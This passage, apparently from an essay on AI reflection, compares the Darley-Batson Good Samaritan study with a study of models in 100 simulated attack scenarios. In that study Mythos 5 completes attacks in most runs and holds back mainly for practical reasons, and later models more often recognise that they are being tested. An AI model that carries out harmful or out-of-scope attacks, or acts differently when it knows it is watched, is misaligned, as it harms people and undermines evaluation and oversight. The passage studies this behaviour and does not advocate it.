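People can also lose sight of their values when a task absorbs them. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students across a campus, past a man slumped in a doorway. Only 10 per cent of those who had been told they were late stopped to help, although some were on their way to give a talk about the Good Samaritan. So a gap between a system's general judgement and its actions does not by itself show that it cannot reflect.

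In a wider test with 100 simulated scenarios, judgement seemed to influence some models more than others. When they held back from an attack, Claude Opus 5 and four other models mainly reasoned that it would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 mainly cited practical obstacles. Mythos 5 carried the attack through to the final stage in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 0.3 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1.

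Mythos 5 could not retrain itself after the incident, whatever it might have concluded about its behaviour, whereas a smoker who knows her weakness can throw away her cigarettes or ask a friend to stop her. Anthropic's later models attacked less often, but they were also more likely to recognise that they were in a test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the change was a real improvement. Either way, the change came from training new models and did not require the old one to learn anything from what it had done.
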